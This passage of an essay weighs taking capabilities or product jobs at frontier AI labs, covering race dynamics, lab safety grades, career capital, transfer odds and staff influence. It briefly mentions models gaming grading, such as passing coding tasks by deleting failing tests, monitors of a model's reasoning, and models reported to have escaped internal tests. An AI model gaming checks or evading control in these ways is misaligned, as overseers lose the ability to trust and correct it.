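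Amodei concedes that this strategy works better for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. He rejects halting AI development because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and companies can build it safely.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. If even the best practices are far from adequate, as Mowshowitz thinks, better practices don't make up for the race to superintelligence. Amodei also says the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading, which weakens the argument that a company needs to lead.

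Some people join Anthropic even though they worry about AI catastrophe. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) looks back on nearly seven years at a large philanthropic funder, where he led a team studying how soon powerful AI might arrive and how badly it might go. He had written long reports on AI systems that seek power and on systems that scheme against their developers. He left to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, and the written constitution behind it. His move supports taking a particular kind of job at Anthropic, one that affects how the model behaves and so has a purpose whether or not the company stays ahead. An engineer who makes pretraining cheaper, or a salesperson, mainly adds speed and revenue, so the case for those jobs depends much more on the claim that Anthropic should lead.

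Shaya Zarkesh, who had a job of that second kind, joined Anthropic in October 2024 to do reinforcement learning research on models that operate computers, later led a research infrastructure team, and resigned in the summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) accepts that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that its staff are unusually altruistic. Zarkesh thinks this is part of the problem, because people who believe their company will do more good than its rivals have a moral reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises that do so.

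The letter traces this through changes in strategy. At first Anthropic was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. In the end, Zarkesh writes, it came to see progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable, and dropped its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic considerably accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and by giving Chinese developers strong models to learn from. (In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one.)

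The letter's most original point is that if Anthropic's speed is justified only because its rivals are worse, then thinking better of them makes its own work harder to defend. Zarkesh fears that this keeps the company suspicious of its rivals and hinders an agreement to slow down. There are some signs that agreement is possible. OpenAI recently published data on how quickly its base models are improving. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, but notes that OpenAI may expect to benefit from rules based on that measure. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes plans for a joint standards body, which the three companies hope to launch by early 2027.

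Zarkesh's letter is one person's account, and nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic. They might have raced each other almost as hard. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with delaying its next large pretraining run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety, which a company that always prioritised its lead would be unlikely to do. But Amodei agrees that leading speeds up the field, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers also criticise the weakened pause commitment. I'd put more weight on those two points than on the letter's account of motives.

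### When the benefit outweighs the speedup

A rough condition shows what someone has to believe to take a capabilities job at the more careful company for this reason. It uses four quantities:

- D is how much lower the risk of catastrophe would be if this company, and not its nearest rival, reached very powerful AI first.
- W is the width, in years, of the range in which the gap between the two companies might fall.
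- k is the share of the company's speedup that the rival matches, by copying it or by spending more.
- h is how much the risk rises for each year sooner that very powerful AI arrives.

If an employee brings the company's progress forward by a time t, its lead grows by (1 − k)t. That raises its chance of being first by (1 − k)t/W, and lowers the risk by D times as much. The cost is at most h × t. The job therefore reduces risk if

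(1 − k) × D / W > h.

The time t cancels out, so the answer is the same for a brilliant researcher and an average one. With invented figures of 5 percentage points for D, one year for W and 2 points for h, the job does good if rivals match less than 60% of the speedup, and may do harm if they match more.

Amodei's view of delay makes the condition harder to meet. If "greatly" reducing the risk means cutting it from 20% to 10%, and this takes one or two extra years, then h is between 5 and 10 points. With the other figures unchanged, the job then does no good even if rivals copy nothing. To recommend it, one would have to think that Anthropic arriving first is worth more than an extra year of safety work for everybody. The condition leaves out any influence the company has on its rivals' practices, which Amodei considers very strong. Someone who agrees should add only the part of that influence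 that depends on the company being ahead as a further benefit.

### How the companies compare

The size of D depends on how much the companies differ. The Future of Life Institute's index is the most detailed recent comparison. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew. The six domains are tests for dangerous capabilities, harms that have already happened, written safety frameworks, plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people, company governance, and openness. Each company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

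| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
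| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

OpenAI's score is just below the cutoff for a C+, and the index lists its grade as C in one place and C+ in another.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind score well above the other companies on safety. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and four of the nine companies have no published safety framework. Helping one of the top three stay ahead of xAI is easier to defend than helping it beat another of the three. Anthropic's lead over the other two comes mostly from its grades on governance, openness and current harms. In existential safety, the domain closest to the risks that worry people facing this choice, it gets the same D+ as OpenAI. The reviewers wrote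 that none of the three had an explicit strategy for existential safety.

All three, along with Meta, have also weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. If so, a leading company can lower standards at other companies as well as raise them.

Jacob Coxon, who did pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, sees little difference between the two companies. When he resigned, he wrote that neither was acting responsibly, according to *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026).

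The grades depend on what companies disclose. The institute says it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, can't verify what companies report, and can't assess how well they protect their model weights. It may also undervalue safety culture, which an employee would see every day. The institute isn't neutral, since it published the 2023 open letter that called for a pause. Its evidence also predates the summer's training pauses and everything Anthropic has done since to slow down. A newer tracker covers how models behave when they act on their own. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that the differences are large and that the worst results came from models whose weights anyone can download.

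None of the index's 37 indicators measures how much a company's progress speeds up its rivals. A company could therefore earn the best grade in every domain and still do more than any other to hasten the arrival of very powerful AI.

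## What the job teaches, and whether people move to safety work afterwards

Someone who thinks faster AI progress is harmful might still take a capabilities or product role for a few years to prepare for safety work. One specialist whom 80,000 Hours surveyed thinks that for a junior technical employee, the skills gained probably do more good than speeding up AI progress does harm. For that to be true, the job has to teach skills that safety work needs and that are hard to learn elsewhere, and the person has to move to safety work afterwards. Many people have described what the job teaches, but almost nobody has counted how many people make the move.

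### What carries over to safety work

Career capital means the skills, knowledge, contacts, reputation and savings that make later work more effective. 80,000 Hours considers frontier AI companies among the best places to build it for a career in AI safety. But some of it transfers to safety work much better than the rest, and some can also be gained at other employers.

Engineering skill is the most obvious gain. Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how models work internally. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described the skill that matters at a large company as the ability to work in a codebase that hundreds of people have written and no one person fully understands, and to know when to dig into someone else's code and when to trust it. This has little to do with the short puzzles of a coding interview, and Nanda thinks it is hard to learn outside a technology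 company.

Safety teams inside companies need that skill badly. For example, a researcher might find the part of a model's internal activity that represents ethical behaviour and want to strengthen it in every answer. The extra arithmetic takes almost no computation, but someone has to add it to code that engineers have tuned for speed and that many other teams depend on, and those teams will worry that it breaks something. In a small research group, short experimental scripts are often enough, so deep engineering experience matters less there.

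AI agents are now taking over some of this work. Nanda expected senior engineering skills to stay useful for longer than ordinary coding. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how its researchers use AI, reports that agents excel at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance has fallen and one team has stopped holding them. Agents still needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks from the preceding six months that would take a person four to eight hours. Even so, someone who takes the job mainly to become a better engineer is probably building the part of their career capital that will lose value soonest.

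Research judgement should stay useful for longer. It includes choosing a problem, designing an experiment that could prove a favourite idea wrong, and knowing when to give up. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. Judgement takes a long time to learn because it may take months to find out whether a project was worth starting, while a programmer knows within minutes or hours whether code works.

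Capabilities research teaches part of the judgement that safety research needs. Another specialist in the 80,000 Hours survey expects safety insights to come from areas that now look like capabilities research, such as how models generalise to unfamiliar situations, and points out that interpretability was on the edge of the safety field a few years earlier. But a job teaches this judgement only if it lets the person choose experiments, and many fallback jobs don't. Supervised research outside the companies may teach it just as well. Nanda had mentored about 50 people in four years. According to the interview, seven of them were doing important work at frontier companies, and several had government or regulatory posts.

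Of the things the job teaches, inside knowledge is the hardest to get elsewhere. Nanda says the people who decide what goes into a frontier model care about four things in a safety technique: whether it solves a problem they have, whether it makes the model worse at anything else, what it costs to run, and how much work it takes to build in. Academic papers often ignore the side effects. A monitor that catches requests for help with cybercrime is of little use if it also blocks many harmless requests. Insiders know which tests their colleagues will want it to pass, including some that are unpublished. Outsiders can learn some of this by asking. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, talk to company staff throughout their projects. Inside knowledge also goes out of date quickly, and confidentiality agreements limit what a former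 employee can do with it.

Contacts matter because safety teams hire largely on recommendations from colleagues they trust. Many people at a frontier company could give such a recommendation, but a salesperson or an engineer in a distant office may never work with anyone the safety team knows. A fellowship mentor can also provide one. Working for a famous company helps a person's reputation too, though Nanda calls a research paper a "portable credential" because good work counts wherever the author did it. Frontier companies keep much of their capabilities research secret, so two years of excellent work may produce nothing an outside employer can read.

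Someone who doesn't get used to spending a frontier salary can save enough in two years to cover a long job search or make up for a lower salary at a non-profit.

The table gives rough judgements of how well other work supplies each part.

| Part of career capital | Value in safety work | Ordinary technology company | AI firm not at the frontier | Independent research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering skill | High inside companies, lower in small groups | Most of it | Most of it, plus machine learning | Little |
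| Research judgement | High | Little | Some | Most of it, with a good mentor |
| Inside knowledge | High, but dates quickly | Almost none | Little | Some, by talking to insiders |
| Contacts in AI safety | High | Few | Few | Many, through fellowships |
| Reputation | Moderate | Some | Some | A lot, if the papers are good |
| Savings | Useful anywhere | Good | Good | Usually negative |

The specialist who favours junior technical jobs thinks that people in business roles learn little that transfers to safety work from raising money for a company or promoting its results. But Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told the group in May 2026 that many of the organisations it surveys lack people who can manage, hire and keep accounts, and that communications is another large gap. A salesperson who learns to run a team could fill one of those jobs, but they could learn this at a well-run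 company outside AI without speeding up AI progress.

For most people, an ordinary technology job and research in the evenings provide much of what a frontier job would. 80,000 Hours recommends trying hard to build career capital elsewhere before accepting a job that does some harm. The case for a frontier job is strongest when the work is technical, involves real choices about experiments, and includes regular contact with a safety team.

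### What the job costs later

Working at a frontier company can also make some safety jobs harder to get. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and outside evaluators may have doubts about applicants who have worked at one, especially those who still have a financial stake in it. Employees usually receive part of their pay in equity. If someone joins an independent evaluator while still owning $1 million of shares in their old company, and their critical report lowers the share price by 10%, they lose $100,000. Readers therefore have a reason to distrust a favourable report by that person, even an honest one.

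Selling the shares removes most of the conflict of interest. Google's shares trade every working day, but employees of a private company can usually sell theirs only when the company arranges a sale. An applicant who hopes to work in government later should ask when they could sell before accepting the job.

Contracts can also limit the safety work a person can do later, because someone who can't criticise a former employer is of little use to an organisation that has to report on that company. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that stopped them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. It dropped the practice after a public outcry, but 80,000 Hours thinks a frontier company could still put pressure on former staff.

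Equity also tends to vest in instalments, which rewards people for staying, at least for the first few years. If a grant vests evenly over four years, someone who leaves after two gives up half of it, so people who planned to stay two years can easily end up staying four.

### How much better the later work has to be

A simple formula shows how these gains compare with the time they take. Suppose a person has N useful years left and spends k of them in the fallback job. They then move to safety work with probability p, either by transferring within the company or by leaving it. Let a year of the safety work they could do today be worth 1, and a year of the safety work they would do after moving be worth m. Starting safety work now is worth N in total, so the fallback is better if

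p × m × (N − k) > N.

If k = 2 and p = 0.6, m must exceed 10/(0.6 × 8), or 2.1, with ten years left, and 4/(0.6 × 2), or 3.3, with four years left. To make up for the lost years and the risk of never moving, two years in the fallback job would have to make the person more than twice as effective in the first case and more than three times as effective in the second. If the person stays four years instead, the ten-year threshold rises to 2.8, and with only four years left no gain is large enough.

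Ordinary learning rarely raises productivity that much. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, another interview from May 2026, Todd says that someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost year in four or five years. The formula gives a similar result: with k = 1, p = 1 and m = 1.2, the person breaks even after six years in total, or five years after the training ends. Two years of 20% gains would give an m of 1.44, well below 2.1. People in safety jobs also learn, so m should include only what the fallback job teaches beyond that.

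Much larger gains are possible over longer periods. Todd thinks that someone who has worked their way up in government for ten years could do perhaps 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. Two years in a junior role is unlikely to have that effect. Someone with a reasonable safety offer should therefore nearly always take it, even if the frontier company would teach them more.

### When no safety job is on offer

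Most people considering a fallback have no such offer, so the right-hand side of the formula is too high for them. Let q be the chance that further searching ends in a safety job, and j the number of years it takes. If other work contributes nothing to safety, the fallback is better if

p × m × (N − k) > q × (N − j).

Suppose the person would otherwise do another fellowship, and would then have a 40% chance of a safety job after a year. With k = 2 and p = 0.6 as before, m now has to exceed only 0.75 if ten years are left, and 1 if four are left. With more than four years left, the job can therefore be worth taking even if it doesn't make the person more effective, because it raises their chance of getting into safety work from 40% to 60%.

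The result is only as reliable as those two guesses. If q is also 0.6, the thresholds rise to 1.1 and 1.5. People tend to be pessimistic about q just after a round of rejections and optimistic about p just after an offer, so it is worth asking someone who hires for safety teams about both.

The formula also leaves out the harm from faster AI progress, which continues for as long as the person stays in the capabilities job. Someone who never moves to safety work may stay for all N years. With ten years left, k = 2 and p = 0.6, the average time in the capabilities job is 2 + 0.4 × 8, or 5.2 years. On the earlier two-hour estimate, other people lose about a quarter of a person-year of safety work for each of those years, or 1.3 person-years in total. Including this loss raises the ten-year threshold for someone with no offer from 0.75 to about 1, and the four-year threshold from 1 to 1.6. A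 person can avoid much of this loss by setting a date to leave if no transfer has come through.

### How many useful years are left

N depends on how soon AI changes the world so much that present plans stop making sense. Todd described three scenarios to 80,000 Hours. In the fastest, companies build an AI system that can do AI research within a couple of years, and the resulting feedback leads to AGI around 2028 to 2030. In the middle one, slower growth in computing power and other bottlenecks delay that system until the early 2030s. In the slowest, the current approach reaches its limits and progress levels off, possibly for several decades.

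Forecasts from people in the industry are mostly close to the fastest scenario. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions, which still takes human judgement. According to Qureshi, who interviewed Todd for 80,000 Hours, Jack Clark of Anthropic sees a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

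Others expect to have more time. In November, Patel (2026) hosted Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Arvind Narayanan (2026), who leads a research team at Princeton, takes the possibility of self-improving AI seriously and expects jobs to become radically different. But he argues that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

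None of these dates is N itself. Todd counts the years in which a person can do the most good, which probably include some after AGI arrives, and advises almost everyone to plan at least five to ten years ahead. OpenAI says its automated researcher would work under human supervision, so people who can supervise it could remain useful well after March 2028. For k = 2, the table shows the smallest m that makes the fallback better than immediate safety work.

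| Useful years left (N) | A forecast that would fit | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | OpenAI meets its goal, and people have little to add afterwards | Never | Never | Never |
| 4 | Todd's fastest scenario | 6.7 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 7 | Todd's middle scenario | 4.7 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | The top of Todd's planning range | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 13 | Erdil's median for full automation | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
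| 30 | Todd's slowest scenario | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

If the horizon is longer than about seven years, its exact length matters much less than the chance of moving to safety work. If that chance is 30%, the person has to become more than three times as effective, however long they have.

Someone unsure how much time remains can weigh two forecasts, one with two useful years left and one with ten. In the short case, the person is still in the fallback job when the two years end and achieves nothing for safety. With p = 0.6 and a 20% chance of the short case, which is Erdil's figure for an intelligence explosion, m must exceed 2.2. With a 50% chance, close to Kokotajlo's view, it must exceed 2.5. The thresholds are close because even immediate safety work would last only two years in the short case, so the person loses little by missing it.

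That changes if those two years are unusually important. Todd reports the argument that the short scenarios offer the most chance to help because they are the most dangerous, with AGI arriving when the world is least prepared. If each of the two years counts three times as much as an ordinary one, the thresholds rise to 2.4 and 3.3. For someone who has no safety offer and a 40% chance of finding one after a year of searching, the forecast barely matters. Without the extra weight, the threshold is about 0.8 whether the chance of the short case is 20% or 50%.

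Todd's advice depends on how much people still have to learn. He thinks new graduates can do little in the next two years and should probably aim for the middle scenario, while established people gain less from preparation and can concentrate on the short scenario. This favours a fallback job for new graduates, provided they would learn more there than in the other work open to them.

### How an internal transfer works

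The simplest route from a fallback job to a safety role is an internal transfer, which usually requires an open post, managers' consent, and proof that the person can do the work. Frontier companies don't appear to publish their transfer rules. Large technology companies commonly let employees apply for internal vacancies after a minimum time in their first job, often about a year. Before accepting an offer, an applicant can ask how long they must wait, whether their manager can delay a move, and whether internal candidates face the full set of interviews.

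The number of open safety jobs depends on the company's priorities. A team growing as fast as Anthropic's alignment science team has many vacancies, while a team of ten with stable funding may have none for a year. Executives can also create safety jobs by reassigning people.

People who do well have a harder time getting their manager's consent to transfer to a safety team. A manager who has spent a year training an engineer loses the benefit of that training when the engineer leaves, so the manager has a reason to delay the transfer of someone whose good work has impressed the safety team. It helps to tell the manager about the plan early and agree on a date after which they won't block the transfer.

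A finished piece of work is better proof of skill than expressions of interest. Nanda says it is much easier to get busy decision-makers to accept code that is already written than to ask them for engineering time. The same probably applies to someone who wants to join a safety team. An engineer who builds a tool the team uses, or fixes a slow evaluation, gives the team's manager first-hand evidence of skill that they lacked when they applied from outside. 80,000 Hours says that researchers and engineers may be able to spend some of their working time with a safety-focused group.

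Some safety teams want such people. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team had recently set up a small engineering group, run by Vikrant Varma, to speed up its researchers' experiments. At Varma's request, Nanda used his 80,000 Hours interview to appeal to good engineers who work quickly in complicated systems, "especially if you work at Google". Nanda said that they could have a large effect even if they knew nothing about research or machine learning, and that they should email him.

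The appeal is a stronger reason to take a job at Google than to take a capabilities role there. An engineer who maintains Google's maps or advertising systems would have the skills Nanda described, and would do far less to speed up AI than one who works on pretraining. The appeal was also a podcast remark about one small group, and there is no public count of how many people replied or joined.

A promise of a later transfer is worth little unless it comes from someone with the power to arrange it, and a recruiter may not have asked the safety team. Todd advises people who want a particular job to ask those already doing it how to spend three months becoming the strongest possible candidate. An applicant can ask the head of the safety team this before accepting an offer.

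### Who has moved, and in which direction

The largest known move from capabilities to safety is Anthropic's reassignment of researchers, which Zarkesh's letter mentions. It shows that such moves can happen quickly when executives want them, and that a capabilities researcher can be useful to a safety team. But those researchers didn't have to compete for a vacancy, so their case doesn't show how often someone who tries to move alone succeeds. More general evidence that employees can move into safety work comes from hiring managers, who told MATS that companies mostly fill jobs implementing safety measures with engineers they already employ.

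Reorganisations also move people out of safety work. OpenAI set up a mission alignment team in September 2024 to promote its stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company later closed the team and moved its seven employees to other teams. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and has since left.

TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeats a Financial Times report that OpenAI shut down its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies having disbanded it and says that leaders for each type of risk now report to its head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February to run preparedness, now works on the implications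 of AI that improves itself, which could well count as safety work but is a different job from the one he was hired to do.

TNW also notes that OpenAI had already dissolved two other safety teams, superalignment and AGI readiness. This is a serious risk for someone planning to transfer after two years, because the team they have in mind may no longer exist and the colleagues who could vouch for them may have left. It is safer to build skills and contacts that several safety teams would value, including teams outside the company.

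Other people have left frontier companies for evaluators, government or independent work. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* mentions Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project after working on policy at OpenAI. Beth Barnes did alignment research at OpenAI before founding METR. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI readiness team, left to work on AI policy. These careers show that people can move from a frontier company to independent work, but all four already had safety or policy jobs when they left, so they are weak evidence about a product engineer's prospects.

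Zarkesh and Jacob Coxon both resigned from capabilities jobs, so their situations are closer to those of people facing this choice. Zarkesh had spent less than two years at Anthropic. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that most people who disagree with a company's mission quit after only a couple of years. If he is right, many people who take a fallback job despite strong doubts will leave at about the time they planned to transfer. Their leaving would count as a success only if they found safety work elsewhere.

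Other people never move to safety work. The specialist who recommends junior technical jobs warns of remaining in a comfortable capabilities role, winning promotion after promotion, and "never quite getting around" to the core safety work. Some may stop wanting to move. People who stay rarely write a public letter or appear in a news story, so the known cases almost certainly make moving look more common than it is.

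### What would have to be measured

No frontier company appears to publish the share of its capabilities or product staff who move to safety work. The 0.6 used in the examples is an assumption, and 0.2 would be as easy to defend. The nearest public figure is Christopher Clay's estimate that about 30 former safety fellows have non-safety jobs at frontier companies, but it shows only where people were at one moment.

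To estimate p, a researcher would have to follow, from the day they were hired, everyone who took a non-safety job at a frontier company and said at the time that they wanted to move to safety work. Each year, the researcher would record whether each person had applied for a transfer, whether they had moved and what the new job involved, and whether they had left the company. The dates of the moves would give k. To estimate q, the researcher would also follow people who turned down similar offers and kept looking. Without that comparison, a high p might only mean that frontier companies hire people who would have found safety jobs anyway.

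Even good data would at first give only a rough estimate of how many people move to safety work. If Clay's 30 people all agreed to take part and 18 of them had moved after three years, the observed rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. The companies could estimate the rate much more precisely from their own personnel records, at least for internal transfers.

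Until they do, an applicant can ask a safety team how many of its members came from other parts of the company in the past two years, and how many others tried to. The applicant needs both numbers to estimate p, because if six people transferred, p could be 50% if 12 people tried to move, or 10% if 60 did.

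## How much employees can influence a company from inside

Someone in a capabilities or product job may be able to make the company safer without joining a safety team. They could fix a flaw in a training task, persuade a manager to delay a launch, or join colleagues in a public protest. If such influence is large enough, it could outweigh the harm from speeding up AI progress.

People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). These standard terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Leaders pay more attention to complaints from people who could leave and would be missed. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about a problem often go first, and those who remain are less likely to complain.

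Hirschman also described how objecting from inside can fail. Some officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration doubted the Vietnam War but stayed, hoping to restrain it. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters, whose objections were predictable and easy to discount. An engineer who raises safety concerns at every meeting risks the same treatment.

### What a junior employee can do

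Almost every technical job gives employees some control over details. For example, an engineer who writes training tasks for a coding model may notice that the model can pass by deleting a failing test. The engineer can close that loophole before the model learns to cheat, without needing an executive's approval.

Neel Nanda thinks a company like Google DeepMind offers many such openings. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he used to think of a company as an efficient market, where someone has already made every profitable change and no other changes are allowed. He now considers this badly wrong. People are busy, and nobody has the job of searching the whole company for missed ways to make models safer. Many changes that nobody opposes don't happen until someone does the work.

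Nanda looks for changes that also solve a problem his colleagues have today. For example, monitoring a model's written reasoning can catch it exploiting flaws in its grading, which improves the product now. The company can later adapt the monitor to look for more dangerous behaviour.

He was mostly describing a safety team, which has a lot of freedom to choose its projects. A new engineer on a pretraining team gets targets from a manager and has to fit other improvements around them. Product staff can choose a safer default or decline to oversell what a model can do. None of these people decides whether the company trains a larger model or when it releases one.

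Executives make those decisions, often with advice from people whose technical judgement they trust. Nanda gives the example of his manager, Rohin Shah, who he thinks has done a lot to move DeepMind in safer directions. Such an adviser finds out who makes each decision, builds a reputation for competence, and tells executives when a fear is exaggerated so that they listen when a concern is serious. This takes a lot of time away from research.

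Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, doubts that most researchers can influence a company from inside. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed both Barnes and Nanda, summarised her view for Nanda. He said that many technical people join frontier companies hoping to affect management's decisions, but that this takes a specialised skill. It requires talking to everyone involved and building a consensus, while a researcher spends most of the week on research and may not be good at internal politics.

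Nanda sees some truth in this. He thinks that joining a frontier company simply out of concern for safety is probably better than nothing, but that people do much better with a plan. He says the vast majority of people who make DeepMind safer do research and engineering rather than advise executives. Their work helps a few respected senior people make their case, for example by showing that a technique works or making it cheaper to run.

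The two sources disagree less than they seem to. Both treat steering a company as skilled work that takes much of a person's time. Nanda's hopeful examples are senior managers and the safety staff who support them, and neither source describes a junior capabilities engineer or a salesperson who changed a company's strategy.

One specialist surveyed for 80,000 Hours' anonymous advice favours joining a company to lobby for safety only in a very senior role. 80,000 Hours itself thinks influence shouldn't be a main reason to join. Elmore (2025), who campaigns for a pause in AI development, calls people deluded if they expect to be the one who influences a frontier company. Elmore accepts that trying to shape the industry's culture made some sense when the companies were small, but thinks it no longer does now that a newcomer joins a thousand others. Influence is also very unequal, so a beginner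 has even less than a thousandth of the total.

### Why replaceable people have little leverage

A threat to resign works if the company would lose more from the departures than from giving in. Suppose n people threaten to leave, each produces v dollars a month more than they cost, and the company needs t months to replace each one. The company has a financial reason to give in if

n × v × t > C,

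where C is the cost of what they demand.

If v is $50,000 a month and t is four months, losing one junior engineer costs the company $200,000. Delaying a major release might cost it $400 million, so 2,000 such engineers would have to threaten to leave together to force a delay. If losing one elite researcher would cost $200 million, two of them would have the same leverage. These figures are invented, but there is a real gap between junior and elite staff. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for the most sought-after researchers drove their pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

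The harder an employee is to replace, the more weight their threat to leave carries, but the more their work speeds up AI progress. This makes it hard to defend a fallback job by claiming both that the work adds little to the pace of progress and that the employee would have leverage over the company.

The table shows which forms of influence people at different levels have.

| Form of influence | Junior capabilities employee | Junior product employee | Senior researcher or executive |
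|---|---|---|---|
| Daily technical decisions | Yes, within their own project | Some, over features and what customers hear | Yes, for whole teams |
| Trusted advice to leaders | Rarely | Rarely | Often |
| Collective pressure | One name among many | One name among many | A name that attracts attention and other signatures |
| Threat to quit | Weak alone | Weaker still | Strong if the person is hard to replace |
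| Disclosure to outsiders | Possible, at high personal risk | Possible, but they usually know less | Possible, and outsiders are quicker to believe them |

### What staff have done together

The most powerful staff protest so far took place at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023, the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff, and within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move there unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

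Junior employees mattered here because almost everyone signed and all of them had another job available. But they overruled the non-profit board that OpenAI had put in control so that somebody could put its mission ahead of profit; they weren't asking for more caution. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis put at risk. The episode shows that employees can force a company to give in when nearly all of them want the same thing and would benefit financially from getting it. Someone who wants the company to slow down can't count on either of these conditions.

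The next prominent letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was published in June 2024 with only 13 signatories. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two had worked at Google DeepMind. Nanda signed it, and six others signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes fail. OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement terms a few weeks earlier, so the letter can't have caused that change, but it did give lawmakers a clear list of protections to consider.

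Early in 2026, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to let the US military use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their own leaders to refuse the same demands. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics think the terms still let the military use its models widely, even to watch US citizens.

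The letter therefore didn't stop OpenAI from making a deal, though it may have affected the terms. Anthropic's own researchers may have had more effect. Curi reports that they complicated the company's later attempts to reach an agreement with the Pentagon.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest of the letters about AI risk, came out in July 2026, after AI models had escaped internal tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. In it, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that automated AI research could make capabilities grow faster than people can understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

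The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown itself, and they asked nothing of their employers. Some wanted more. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that companies should start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world is in a "deadly race" and has to coordinate to slow it down. Product staff also took part, including Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager at Anthropic, who commented that the pace pressures companies to cut corners on safety.

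### What changed at OpenAI in the autumn

By October, OpenAI had changed its position on several political questions. According to Curi, researchers and other employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. OpenAI supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, cancelled plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

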